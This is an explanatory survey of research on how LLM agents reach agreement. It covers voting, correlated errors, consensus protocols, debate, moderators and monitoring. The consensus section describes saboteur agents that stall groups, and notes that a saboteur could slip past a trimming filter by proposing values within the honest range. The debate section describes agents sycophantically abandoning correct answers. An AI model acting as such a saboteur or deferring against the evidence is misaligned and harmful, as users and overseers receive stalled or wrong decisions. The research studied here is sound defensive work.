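# Reaching agreement among LLM agents and between agents and humans

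## What agreement means and why it is an open problem

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on text to produce more text. An LLM agent is a program that uses an LLM to choose actions based on its situation and then carries them out, often with tools (a search engine, a calendar, a payment form) and a memory of earlier steps. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, possibly including humans, that exchange messages and whose actions affect one another.

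Suppose a woman must be in Lisbon by noon on Tuesday, wants to spend less than €600 and refuses to fly overnight. She asks three LLM agents to arrange the trip. One looks for flights, one looks for a hotel, and one watches the budget and pays. The three have to agree on a single plan that she would accept, but they could agree on one she would reject, or find one she would accept and fail to agree on it.

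In February 2025, Jinwei Hu, Yi Dong, Xiaowei Huang and six co-authors presented this double demand as an unsolved problem in a position paper (a paper that argues for a direction of research), which they revised in October 2025. They argue that aligning agents individually doesn't make a system reliable, because the uncertainties in LLM agents' outputs compound when the agents pass work to each other. They say existing systems have little protection against this beyond simple predefined rules.

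### Alignment, agreement and consensus

Alignment is one agent's conformity to an outside standard, such as human intent or values. Developers mostly pursue it through training. In the best-known method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences. They then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Hu and colleagues use "agreement" broadly, to describe a whole system whose members understand one another, act coherently and keep to human aims. Consensus is narrower and means only that all agents hold the same answer or value, whether or not it is right.

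Hu and colleagues give the example of a warning, "slow down due to road conditions". Suppose every vehicle on a road accepts it, but one slows by ten kilometres an hour while the one in front of it brakes to a crawl. The vehicles have consensus on the message, and each may well be aligned, since a passenger could approve of either response taken alone. The system still lacks agreement because the warning didn't specify exactly what to do.

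Agents can also agree on a wrong answer. If all three travel agents have the wrong date for Tuesday, they will understand each other and make bookings that fit together but are for the wrong day. Such agreement is common. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) discussed 4,158 ten-option exam questions over four rounds. They ended unanimous but wrong on 586 questions (14.1%), including 469 of the 1,963 on which they had initially disagreed. Stronger current models would presumably make fewer of these errors, but their unanimity still wouldn't show which answers were wrong.

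In a third case, the agents agree with each other but not with their user. The flight agent finds an overnight flight for €90, the hotel agent points out that it saves a night's stay, and the budget agent pays. There is no misunderstanding or factual error, but the woman had ruled out night flights. Under the broad definition, this system has no agreement. But Hu and colleagues also use agreement between agents to mean that an agent accurately processes the others' intent, information and output, and the three agents did well by that standard.

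A good system should sometimes lack consensus, so consensus is not a weak form of agreement that only needs strengthening. Hu and colleagues observe that a majority vote suits content recommendation but fails in health care, where one dissenting expert's opinion can be critical.

### Drift, conflict and agents that vary

Two kinds of failure recur in both papers. In knowledge drift, agents' reasoning gradually moves away from the facts over many exchanges. In knowledge conflict, agents hold contradictory information or draw contradictory conclusions from the same information. Drift can happen without conflict, for example when one agent offers a persuasive but mistaken rationale, the others defer to it, and a correct minority view disappears.

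Older multi-agent systems had both problems in a milder form. Their agents exchanged fixed-format messages that each had one programmed meaning, and the same input produced the same behaviour. When two agents conflicted, an engineer could replay the exchange and see where the conflict began. LLM agents communicate in ordinary language and can behave differently when given the same input.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models 8,000 times on 200 questions that call for several searches. Ten runs of one agent on one question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave 19 office tasks to six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times each. The agents were more consistent in the order they called their tools (0.87, where 1 means identical)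 than in the details they passed to those tools (0.69, falling to 0.52 when the request was ambiguous). Their final texts matched word for word in under 5% of cases.

Some of this variation is an unintended result of how models are run. Operators can set a model always to pick its most probable next word, which should make its output deterministic. But Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports 80 distinct answers to 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B under that setting. The first 102 tokens (word fragments) were the same every time, after which 992 answers gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. When the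 calculation routines kept that order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

That fix doesn't work for agents performing tasks, because their environment also varies. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that a slightly different search result can lead an agent to act differently even when the model is deterministic.

This variation adds a lot of noise to any search for conflict or drift. Two agents that contradict each other may have different information, or they may have sampled different answers from the same distribution, and the only way to find out is to run them repeatedly. A change in an agent's reasoning between Monday and Friday may be drift or chance. Much of the noise is harmless, though. In Yagubyan's data, variation in details had no significant relation to success, but variation in the order of tools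 did. Agents got 90.2% of runs right where that order was stable and 61.2% where it wasn't. A monitor that compared actions would therefore be more useful than one that compared wording, which would raise the alarm almost every time.

### What Hu and colleagues ask for

They first ask that agents measure their uncertainty and pass it on. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, explain why passing uncertainty on is a separate job from estimating it. An employee asks an assistant whether a contractor may have an exception for a laptop under the travel policy. The search finds rules about employees and almost nothing about contractors. That gap is a reason for doubt, but the model can still write a fluent answer. If the software doesn't pass the doubt on with the answer, later reviewers can't recover it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026)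 calls this loss confidence laundering.

*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) offers a way of doing the sums. An agent's output is wrong if the agent makes a mistake of its own or takes over a mistake from a message it received. If $\ell$ is the chance of a mistake of its own, $u_p$ the chance that message $p$ is wrong, and $a_p$ the chance that the agent accepts that message, then the agent's total risk is

$$u = 1-(1-\ell)\prod_p (1-a_p u_p).$$

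If an agent has a 5% error rate and reads two messages, each 10% likely to be wrong and 80% likely to be accepted, multiplying the chances of avoiding each error gives an overall error rate of about 20%. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that under this method a sender's mistake can only raise the receiver's risk, and that the agent itself reports the acceptance probability. The method also treats the errors as independent, but agents that run on the same model probably go wrong together.

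The second request is for proven bounds on drift. Hu and colleagues' example of the kind of guarantee they have in mind is conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers and ensures that the set contains the truth at a chosen rate, say 95%. In Wang and colleagues' version it works as follows. The agents each state a probability for every option, and the program averages them. It does this first for a batch of questions with known answers, and records how far short of certainty the average fell on the true option. From these shortfalls it takes the threshold $\hat q$ that about 95% of them stay under (with a small correction for the size of the batch). For a new question $x$ it then keeps every option $y$ whose averaged probability $P$ is high enough:

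$$C(x)=\{\,y : 1-P(y\mid x)\le \hat q\,\}.$$

If one option is left, the system acts on it, and if several are left, it passes the question to a human. The agents' probabilities needn't be honest or accurate, because bad ones only make the sets of remaining options larger. The method does require new questions to come from the same source as the old ones, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no difference.

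The guarantee held up well. With a target of 95%, the sets contained the true answer between 93.0% and 97.6% of the time, depending on subject and round. But the guarantee is an average over questions, and it hides large differences between subjects in how well the method separated wrong unanimous answers from right ones. In law, the threshold was so loose that it excluded an option only if the agents gave it a probability below 0.3%. The sets averaged almost seven of the ten options, and the method flagged 97.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 95.9% of the right ones. In mathematics, nearly every set contained a single answer, and the method flagged only 11.4% of the wrong unanimous answers. It worked better in chemistry, where it flagged 82.5% of the wrong ones and 18.8% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues report that the method caught 81.9% of wrong unanimous answers across all eight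 subjects, while a simple rule to act only when the averaged probability reaches 95% caught 79.4%.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, seeks a guarantee closer to the individual case. The user sets how often the system may act on a wrong answer, and the system acts only when similar past discussions were right often enough. With the same three models, it used 9–12% of the permitted errors on the benchmarks where it acted at all, and handled up to 84% of questions alone. The error rate is low partly by design, because the procedure picks an error budget of which it expects to use at most a tenth. The proof also depends on a limit on how much information the program loses when it reduces a discussion to two numbers, and the experimenters set that limit by hand, at 2%.

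None of this bounds drift yet. Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration, and drift breaks that assumption. If the agents have changed each other's views by a system's tenth week, a guarantee calibrated on its first week may no longer hold.

Hu and colleagues propose handling conflicts with a layered design based on the belief-desire-intention model, an older scheme for building agents that separates an agent's beliefs, its desires (what it is trying to bring about) and its intentions (what it has committed itself to doing). This separation helps identify the source of a conflict. Two travel agents with different dates for Tuesday have a conflict of belief, and a calendar settles it. The vehicles share a belief (the road is bad) and a desire (to arrive safely) but differ in intention, so an agreed speed would help them, but more facts about the road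 won't. However, an LLM has no separate components for beliefs, desires and intentions. A designer can make it write them down, but the written intention may not be what drives its behaviour.

They also want measures that track agreement over time. The February paper collects candidates from earlier work: the spread of the agents' opinions, the time until their differences fall below a threshold, scores for how much each agent trusts its neighbours, and the similarity in meaning of their texts. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines twelve such quantities into one index and declares drift when it stays below 0.75 for three successive windows of 50 interactions. He reports that drift cuts task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, but these figures come from simulated workflows, so they mostly reflect what he put into the simulation. One component of the index, the share of decisions on which the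 agents reach a large majority, rises even when they converge on a mistake.

The last component is the moderator, a human, program or mixture of both that watches the agents, checks their agreement and steps in when agreement fails. Hu and colleagues don't want the moderator to be just another LLM, because it would be open to the same biases as the agents it judges, and they consider purely human supervision too laborious for large systems. Their moderator combines fixed rules and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) with an LLM's flexibility, and has recovery procedures for bringing the agents back into agreement.

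### The October 2025 version

The rework treats agreement as one part of responsibility over the whole life of a system, alongside uncertainty and security. Each of the three is meant to combine human values with objective checks. The rework also defines human roles more specifically. Regulators turn principles into specifications at the design stage, experts build in the guarantees, evaluators test the deployed system, and monitors watch it afterwards. The moderator becomes a joint layer of human and AI overseers. A table extends the argument to ten application areas, but showing where agreement would matter isn't evidence that anyone can achieve it there.

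The new version also answers the objection that formal verification can't scale to LLMs because the models are too large and too random, and a group of them keeps changing as its members interact. Hu and colleagues concede that verifying a full system is impractical. They point instead to doubly-efficient debate, a protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras in which two AI systems argue over a claim and a verifier checks only a small, constant number of steps. An honest debater can win with a modest amount of computation even if its opponent has unlimited computation.

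This is a fair reply to the claim that no proofs are possible, but it doesn't provide the proofs they asked for. The theorem covers two opponents contesting an argument that can be broken into checkable steps. The three travel agents are colleagues with no reason to expose each other's mistakes, and the question "would she mind a night flight?" can't be broken into such steps.

Neither paper reports an experiment, which is normal for a position paper. The lack of a formal definition of agreement is a more serious problem, because without one nobody can prove a bound on agreement or say when a moderator has restored it. The word covers at least four things: agreement on outputs, decisions, strategies, and the meaning of messages. A program can test agreement on outputs by comparing answers, and agreement on decisions by comparing actions, as Yagubyan did. Testing agreement on strategies takes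 longer, because a tester has to watch the agents over many situations. Two agents can choose the same flight today, one because it is cheap and the other because it is short, and choose different flights tomorrow. To test whether agents give a message the same meaning, someone has to vary the circumstances and check whether their responses still fit together. The vehicles would have passed any test that checked only the wording of the warning. Agents can also agree in all four ways after losing track of what their user wanted.

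## Votes and consensus protocols

The cheapest way to get one answer out of several agents is to let each answer alone and take the most frequent answer. Suppose five agents face a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 0.683.$$

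If 101 independent agents are each right with probability 0.6, their majority is right with probability about 0.98, and this approaches 1 as more agents join. This is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which also shows that voting makes results worse when agents are wrong more often than right. If five agents are each right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.317, and adding agents lowers this further. On a ten-option question, however, the correct answer can still get the most votes when each agent is right 40% of the time, provided the wrong votes scatter over the other nine options.

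The theorem requires the agents' errors to be independent. Suppose each agent is right with probability 0.6, but half the time they all copy a single answer, and the rest of the time they answer independently. A majority vote of five agents is then right with probability 0.641. Adding agents improves the vote only when they answer independently, so even a group large enough never to err in those cases would be right with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 overall.

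*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general form. Let $S$ be everything the agents have in common on a question, such as training data or a misleading phrase in the prompt, and let $p(S)$ be each agent's chance of being right given $S$. As the group grows,

$$\Pr[\text{majority wrong}]\;\to\;\Pr\!\left[p(S)<\tfrac12\right].$$

In the example, this is the 20% of cases where everyone copies a wrong draw. If a shared cause still leaves each agent better than chance, correct votes will outnumber errors in a large enough group.

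Researchers often summarise shared error as an effective number of agents. If $n$ agents have an average error correlation of $\rho$ between pairs, their vote share fluctuates as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts by one model count as 2.6, as *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) points out for competition mathematics. The number is easy to misread, though. The copying agents have a correlation of 0.5, so they are never worth more than two independent ones. Yet their vote can get arbitrarily close to 0.8, while three independent agents manage only 0.648. A low effective number is a warning about how much evidence a vote contains, but it doesn't predict the vote's accuracy.

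### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a separate leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42% against 13%. Wrong votes are therefore much less scattered than a plurality vote needs them to be. Models from the same company agreed more on errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

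Random picking is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options attract all models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated from the other models how strongly each question's wrong options attract models. Their 38 models still failed together more often than these estimates predicted.

Recent models also tend to make the same errors, so a majority vote among them can add little accuracy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority was right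 93.3% of the time, barely above their average. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority was right less often (68.0%) than the average model (71%).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even the panel's unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The majority opinion of 100 human annotators defined the correct answer, and Kohli deliberately included items that divided them. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be a shared reading that most annotators did not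 choose.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions and found that wrong models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote scored 84.3% and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, so they conclude that voting doesn't help. That conclusion is too harsh, because the vote beat the average model by almost ten points and scored higher than eleven of the fifteen, and an operator without a Colombian law exam to test them on wouldn't know which model to pick. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which they treat as a sign that voting discarded correct answers the group could have given, but fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

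### Diversity and weights

People seem better suited to voting than models because their errors are less correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three older models, including GPT-4o, had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. An operator can try to make the models more different, but the obvious ways of doing so have a poor record. In *Model Capability Dominates*, giving each copy of a model its own solving strategy didn't fix the problem. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, which doubled the effective number of judges to 3.8. The mixed panel's vote was the best of all on the safety pairs, but on the general pairs (91.5%) it was worse than the vote of the three frontier models alone.

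Choosing models whose answers differ in meaning doesn't work either. In Tieman and Markou's data, such differences had almost no relation to how often two models failed together. A measure based on compression did better. It tests how much one model's text helps a compression program shorten another's, then subtracts the part that depends only on which characters the texts contain. The pairs furthest apart on this measure had about half the excess shared failure of the closest pairs. The study didn't test whether panels of these more distant models vote better.

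The other remedy is to give some votes more weight. This can help when a specialist would otherwise be outvoted, which Hu and colleagues worry about in medicine. Suppose one specialist is right 90% of the time and four generalists are each right 60% of the time, all independently. The majority is right 79% of the time, so the specialist alone would do better. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives the specialist 2.20 and the four generalists 1.62 combined, so the specialist's vote always decides the outcome.

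This requires knowing who the specialist is, and it does little to correct shared errors. In Kohli's panels, weighting by accuracy and an established statistical method for combining unreliable raters closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) also uses agents' behavior during a debate to decide when to overturn a majority.

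### Getting agents to hold the same value

A vote gives an answer to whoever counts it, but the agents themselves may go on holding different ones. That won't do if the flight agent and the hotel agent must both act on the same date. Computer scientists have studied this problem since long before LLMs, and they ask three things of a consensus protocol:

- Validity: any value that a correct process decides on is one that a correct process proposed.
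- Agreement: no two correct processes decide on different values.
- Termination: every correct process eventually decides.

A group that settles on the wrong Tuesday can satisfy all three.

The difficult cases involve Byzantine agents, which may behave arbitrarily and try to prevent consensus. Suppose a Byzantine budget agent tells the flight agent that the trip is on Monday and the hotel agent that it is on Tuesday. When those two compare the dates they were given, the flight agent can't tell whether the budget agent gave out two dates or the hotel agent is misreporting. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without some way to authenticate relayed messages, a fully connected group needs at least $3B+1$ agents to withstand $B$ Byzantine ones, so it needs at least four to withstand one.

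The theorem shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but LLM agents told to agree don't necessarily behave like that algorithm. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) found in *Can AI Agents Agree?* that they often don't. In groups of 4, 8 or 16, each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to converge on one of those starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a justification, read everyone else's, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

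Without any saboteurs, 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid consensus. Qwen3-14B agents reached it in 67.4% of their runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B agents in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen, and most failures were timeouts. Merely warning the Qwen3-14B agents that saboteurs might exist cut their success from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding one real saboteur to eight honest agents made the success rate collapse, mostly by stalling the group and seldom by steering it to a bad number.

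These saboteurs couldn't even tell different agents different things, as the budget agent did, because the rules made every agent send the same message to all. Without saboteurs, an ordinary program can solve the game in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. The LLM agents had to find such a convention by talking. The large gap between the two Qwen models suggests that a frontier model would do much better, but since the convention takes one line of code, it would be strange to rely on a better model to find it.

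Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, apply a classical filter to the agents' proposals. Before each round, the filter sorts the proposals and discards the $B$ lowest and the $B$ highest, and the LLM sees only the rest. With 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B in a fully connected network, the filter raised the success rate to about 100%. Unfiltered groups failed even when saboteurs were well below a third of the total. In one set of ten trials with two saboteurs, filtering raised the success rate from 10% to 100%.

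Part of that gain occurs even without saboteurs. When there were none, discarding the six lowest and six highest proposals still raised success from 60% to 100%, because the agents saw only a few values near the middle and had little left to disagree about. Overestimating the number of saboteurs therefore did no harm, which is useful to operators who don't know how many they face.

The result is still narrow. It covers one small model and agreement on a single integer, and the saboteurs had instructions to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a saboteur could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range. When agents could hear only some of the others, the filter added little because the honest majority already did well without it. The filter also needs proposals that it can sort. Travel plans can be sorted by price, but the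 most expensive plan isn't necessarily the sabotaged one.

The two papers' success rates aren't comparable because they define "valid consensus" differently. Berdoz and colleagues require the common value to be one of the honest agents' starting numbers, whereas Anand and Pappas require only that all honest agents hold the same value at the end. If honest agents start at 10, 20 and 30 and settle on 17, their consensus is valid only under Anand and Pappas's definition. The same is true if saboteurs drag them to 49. Anand and Pappas also stop the game after a fixed number of rounds and check the numbers, so their agents never have to recognise that they have agreed.

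### Agreement on answers that can be wrong

On a real question, a protocol also needs a way to judge whether an agreement can be trusted. *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) takes into account the agents' confidence as well as their number. An agent's "belief" is the probability that its model assigned to its own answer. Discussion stops early only if more than two thirds of the agents agree and they hold more than 80% of the group's total belief. If five of seven agents answer A with belief 0.5 each and two answer B with belief 0.9 each, A has enough agents but only 58% of the belief, so the discussion continues. The program then chooses which other agents each agent listens to. For example, it pairs the least confident member of the most uncertain group with a confident agent that gave a different answer.

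With seven agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored 80.6% on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 78.5% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, while the best rival scores were 78.9% and 76.5%. Replacing the belief test with a plain two-thirds count lowered the method's scores to 78.0% and 77.1%. When agents took input only from supporters, they reached more consensus but got fewer answers right. The theory behind the method is weaker than these results because it treats answers as numbers that agents average, and multiple-choice options can't be averaged. Seven copies of one model may also make the same mistake with high confidence.

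Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, use persistence instead of confidence. Their protocol, Aegean, works like this with three agents:

1. A leader, which is one of the agents, sends out the task. Each agent returns an answer with its reasoning, and the leader waits only for a quorum, here two of the three, so that a slow agent can't hold up the rest.
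2. The leader sends the collected answers and reasoning to all the agents, and each writes a revised answer.
3. The leader collects a quorum of revised answers and checks whether enough of them (at least $\alpha$, here two) match in meaning.
4. A matching answer becomes the candidate, and the leader outputs it once it has kept its support for $\beta$ consecutive rounds, here two. If another answer takes over, the count starts again.

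In an example of how Aegean works, two agents answer 17 because of faulty arithmetic and the third correctly answers 13. A majority vote would output 17, but Aegean only makes it the candidate. After reading the others' reasoning, the first agent notices its error and the answers become 13, 17, 13, which makes 13 the candidate with a count of one. It keeps its majority in the next round, so the leader outputs it.

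Waiting for that extra round raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 85% with $\beta=1$ to about 98% with $\beta=2$. Longer waits brought no further improvement. With GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Aegean was also 2.7 to 6.2 times faster than a system that waited for every agent. However, requiring a majority to persist only removes accidental majorities, not mistakes that the agents share.

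Ruan and colleagues nevertheless claim a proof about quality. They drop the requirement that all agents end with the same answer. Instead, every output must be at least as good as the best of the answers that some majority of agents gave on their own, and later outputs must never be worse than earlier ones. Agents may crash or stall, but the proof doesn't cover saboteurs. It rests on an assumption about what happens when an agent reads a set $S$ of answers with their reasoning. If $R(S)$ is the answer it then writes and $Q$ measures quality, they assume

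$$Q(R(S))\ge Q(s)\quad\text{for every } s\in S.$$

An agent that reads others' answers never does worse than the best of them. The first quorum contains the answers of a majority, so everything the agents write after reading it is at least as good as the best answer in it. The same holds from each round to the next. If a leader fails, its successor can recover the latest set of answers because any two majorities share a member.

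The argument depends almost entirely on this assumption, which is too strong. If it held, every agent would match the best answer after one exchange, and there would be little reason to count votes or wait for stability. It fails in the paper's own example, where the second agent reads the correct answer, 13, and still answers 17.

It also fails in their test, which paired a weak model, Llama 3.1-8B, with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1, and measured accuracy before and after each model read the other's work. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU and AIME, a mathematics competition.

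| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after | R1 before | R1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| MMLU | 43% | 79% | 62% | 63% |
| AIME | 3% | 54.4% | 70% | 72% |

Ruan and colleagues take this as support for their assumption, since the weak model improved greatly and the strong one stayed stable. But the assumption requires Llama, after reading R1's answers, to do at least as well as R1. On AIME, R1 had scored 70%, and Llama scored only 54.4% after reading its answers. In at least 14 of 90 attempts, then, Llama had read a correct solution and still gave a wrong answer.

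The proof assumes that no agent changes a correct answer to a wrong one in any round. R1's stable average doesn't show that this holds, because gains and losses cancel in an average. On AIME, R1 changed its answer in 10 of the 90 attempts and ended with about two more correct answers. It may have corrected two answers and replaced one wrong answer with another in the other eight attempts, or it may have corrected six and changed four from correct to wrong. The published averages are consistent with both. Agents do abandon correct answers in experiments on debate.

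## Debate and sycophantic convergence

In multi-agent debate, agents answer a question independently, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After a few rounds, they usually vote. Du and colleagues (2023) popularized the method with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They hoped that an agent would notice its mistake when it read a sound solution. But several agents can beat a single one just by voting, without any debate, so the useful comparison is between a debate and a vote among the same agents.

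### Debate against a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made this comparison with five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. It tested three forms of debate: every agent read all the others' answers, each agent read only some of them, or a central agent merged the answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the first answers was right 76.9% of the time on average, compared with 73.8% for the best debate setting and 72.1% for a single agent. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. Longer debates were mostly less accurate than short ones.

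For Qwen, the whole gap between the vote and the debate comes from one benchmark of simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six, the debate averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote stays about two points ahead of the debate even without the arithmetic. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which Choi and colleagues tried on two benchmarks, the vote and the best debates did equally well. Debate thus usually added little to a vote, took more computation, and sometimes made accuracy much worse.

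Choi and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain this. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and it gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. When it reads the group's answers, it adds one unit of weight to an option for each agent that chose it. Let $p_t$ be an agent's belief in the right answer after round $t$. If the agents it reads have, on average, the same belief as it does, then

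$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{earlier rounds}]=p_{t-1}.$$

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Individual debates drift towards the truth or away from it, but the average stays where it was.

Suppose five agents face a yes-or-no question, each with weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Each is right with probability 0.6, and a vote at this point is right with probability 0.683, as before. Now every agent reads all five answers, its own included. If $k$ of them were right, everyone's belief becomes $(3+k)/10$. On average $k$ is 3, so the average belief is still 0.6. But the agents have now all read the same five answers, and an unlucky set pulls them all the wrong way together. If $M(p)$ is the chance that most of five agents are right when each has belief $p$, the next vote is right with probability

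$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{5-k}\,M\!\left(\tfrac{3+k}{10}\right)\approx 0.667.$$

After another round it falls to 0.662. No agent has become worse on average, but their errors are no longer independent. The agents in this model also count the same evidence repeatedly, because the second round of answers adds no new information but each answer is again given a full unit of weight.

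The theorem's weak point is that its agents only count answers, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess carry equal weight. The model can't be used to test whether reading good reasons helps, because it assumes that reasons have no effect. The premise of equal average beliefs matters less. It fails when a specialist debates with generalists, but Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups, where a group-level measure of belief stays constant instead. In their experiments, individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. That fits the theorem, but it would also happen if good arguments corrected some agents while bad ones misled as many others.

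Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025; a different Hu) prove an opposing theorem, in which agents infer an underlying idea from what the others write. If at least one first answer fits the true idea better than any false one, reading it raises the chance that the next answers are right, and under further conditions debate beats the vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents the two theorems side by side. They are mathematically compatible but differ in whether they assume that a correct argument looks better to its readers than a wrong one. Aegean's proof also assumed that it does.

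### Making debate beat the vote

Debate is no longer a martingale if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. To try to achieve this, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained agents to attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer, rewarding them for being right and for being confident only when they were right. They also sampled ten first answers and started the debate from the five that differed most. With both changes, debate beat the vote on all eight test sets for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.2 to 7.1 points.

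Some of that gain comes from the training rather than the confidence reports. Zhu and colleagues trained a control model the same way but without the reward for confidence. Compared with that control, which also started from diverse answers, the confidence reports changed accuracy by −0.1 to +5.2 points. They improved accuracy in fifteen of the sixteen comparisons, which is still good evidence that they help.

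Diversity without confidence made it much more likely that some agent began with the right answer (91% of the time instead of 79% for Qwen), but accuracy on the full MMLU benchmark fell by about two points for both models. The selection rule makes such losses likely. If eight of ten sampled answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the rule keeps both wrong ones, so at most three of the five debaters start out right.

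Yoa and colleagues instead restrict debate to the questions where it might be useful. One agent answers alone, and the program checks the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. If they are high, it stops. Otherwise it calls another agent to attack the answer, then one to support the first agent's reasoning, and finally an expert if doubt remains. The probabilities helped predict accuracy on mathematics problems, where answers in which every word had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, and those with any word below 0.5 only 50.9%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the method scored 65.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, against 62.7% for a vote and 62.1% for ordinary debate. The lead over the vote is about five questions, which could easily be luck. The reduction in tokens is more convincing. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems,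 the method was at least as accurate as the vote and ordinary debate, and it used 1,100 tokens per problem, compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for debate.

### Why agents give up right answers

Sycophantic convergence is consensus that arises because agents defer to one another and not because the reasons are good. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measure it with a disagreement collapse rate. They take the debates in which the agents initially disagree and at least one is right, and count the share that do not end with everyone right. With Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, the rates were:

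| Agents | MMLU Pro | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 55–63% | 80–86% |
| Three | 27–37% | 43–52% |

The rate also counts debates in which the agents keep disagreeing, so a high rate isn't necessarily a sign of sycophancy. Two agents that never changed their minds would score 100% without being sycophantic at all, while two that settled every dispute by tossing a coin would score 50%. The improvement with a third agent doesn't necessarily mean that agents resist pressure better either, because when two of the three start out right, following the majority gives the right answer. Adding a judge to a pair of Qwen agents cut the rate on CommonsenseQA from 82% to 41%, but a judge has to pick an answer, so no debate can end in disagreement.

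Yao and colleagues support their explanation with a second measure. They used GPT-5-mini to score how far each agent in the debates echoed the others without reasoning of its own. Agents with higher scores abandoned right answers more often (a correlation of 0.90). However, an agent that drops a right answer for a neighbour's wrong one will tend to score high for echoing, so the two measures overlap.

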